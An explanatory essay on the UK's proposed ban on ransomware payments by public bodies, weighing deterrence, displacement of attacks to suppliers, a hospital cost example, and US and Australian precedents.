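Around half of British businesses in a government survey already had a rule or policy against paying ransoms, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But a gang usually can't see such a policy, and directors can drop it on the day of an attack. A law against paying is public and harder to undo, so it comes closer to Schelling's idea of a useful commitment.

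A ban could also encourage organisations to prepare, because they could no longer rely on paying. Jen Ellis, a consultant and member of the Ransomware Task Force, made this argument to the BBC, though she doubted that a ban on this scale would stop the attacks.

Her doubts seem justified. At a 2025 workshop held by the defence think tank RUSI, some participants said that most attackers are opportunists who don't specifically target Britain, and that Britain probably has fewer than one in ten of the world's victims. If Britain had 5 per cent of the world's victims and the ban covered a fifth of those in Britain, it would remove at most about 1 per cent of potential payers, too few to drive a gang out of business. The ban could still protect the bodies it covers, but only if gangs check whom they have attacked before doing the damage.

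Gangs that do check may turn to private firms instead. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts that attacks will shift to companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences. Hospital suppliers are a particular problem because an attack on one can disrupt the hospital, and the supplier is still allowed to pay.

The value of a ban on ransom payments to the organisations it covers depends largely on how much they would have saved by paying. Suppose a ransomware attack costs a hospital £10 million if it refuses to pay. If a £1 million ransom would prevent all the damage, the ban has to deter more than 90 per cent of attacks to leave the hospital better off. If the hospital would still suffer £6 million of disruption after paying, paying costs it £7 million and the ban has to deter only more than 30 per cent. The slow and unreliable recovery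 that often follows payment therefore strengthens the case for a ban. A ban also keeps money from gangs that attack other people, a further benefit that isn't counted in the hospital's own costs.

The calculation leaves out patients who might die while the hospital's systems are down. A minister could make exceptions for such cases, but gangs would then have a reason to put lives at risk. Kev Breen of the security company Immersive warned in TechInformed's *UK ransomware payment ban divides opinion* that victims might pay secretly, as some Italian families did, and that gangs might become more destructive. A hospital with audited accounts would find it harder than a family to hide a ransom, especially a large one.

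In the United States, North Carolina and Florida already forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransoms, and North Carolina also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. Both laws took effect in 2022, but TechRound says there is little data on the results. Comparing local governments there with those in neighbouring states would test the bans more fairly than counting attacks before and after, since ransomware was changing everywhere at the time. But few local governments are attacked in any one year, and one that has paid illegally is unlikely to report it.

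Australia has not banned ransomware payments, but since 30 May 2025 businesses with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars have had to report any payment within 72 hours of making it. They need not report attacks in which they pay nothing, so the reports will show how much victims pay but not how many refuse. Britain's proposed duty to report both attacks and payments would let researchers calculate the share of victims who pay without relying on companies that sell negotiation or security. Researchers could also see whether attacks moved from the bodies covered by the ban to firms that could still pay, but only if public bodies also had to report attacks and reporting started well before the ban.
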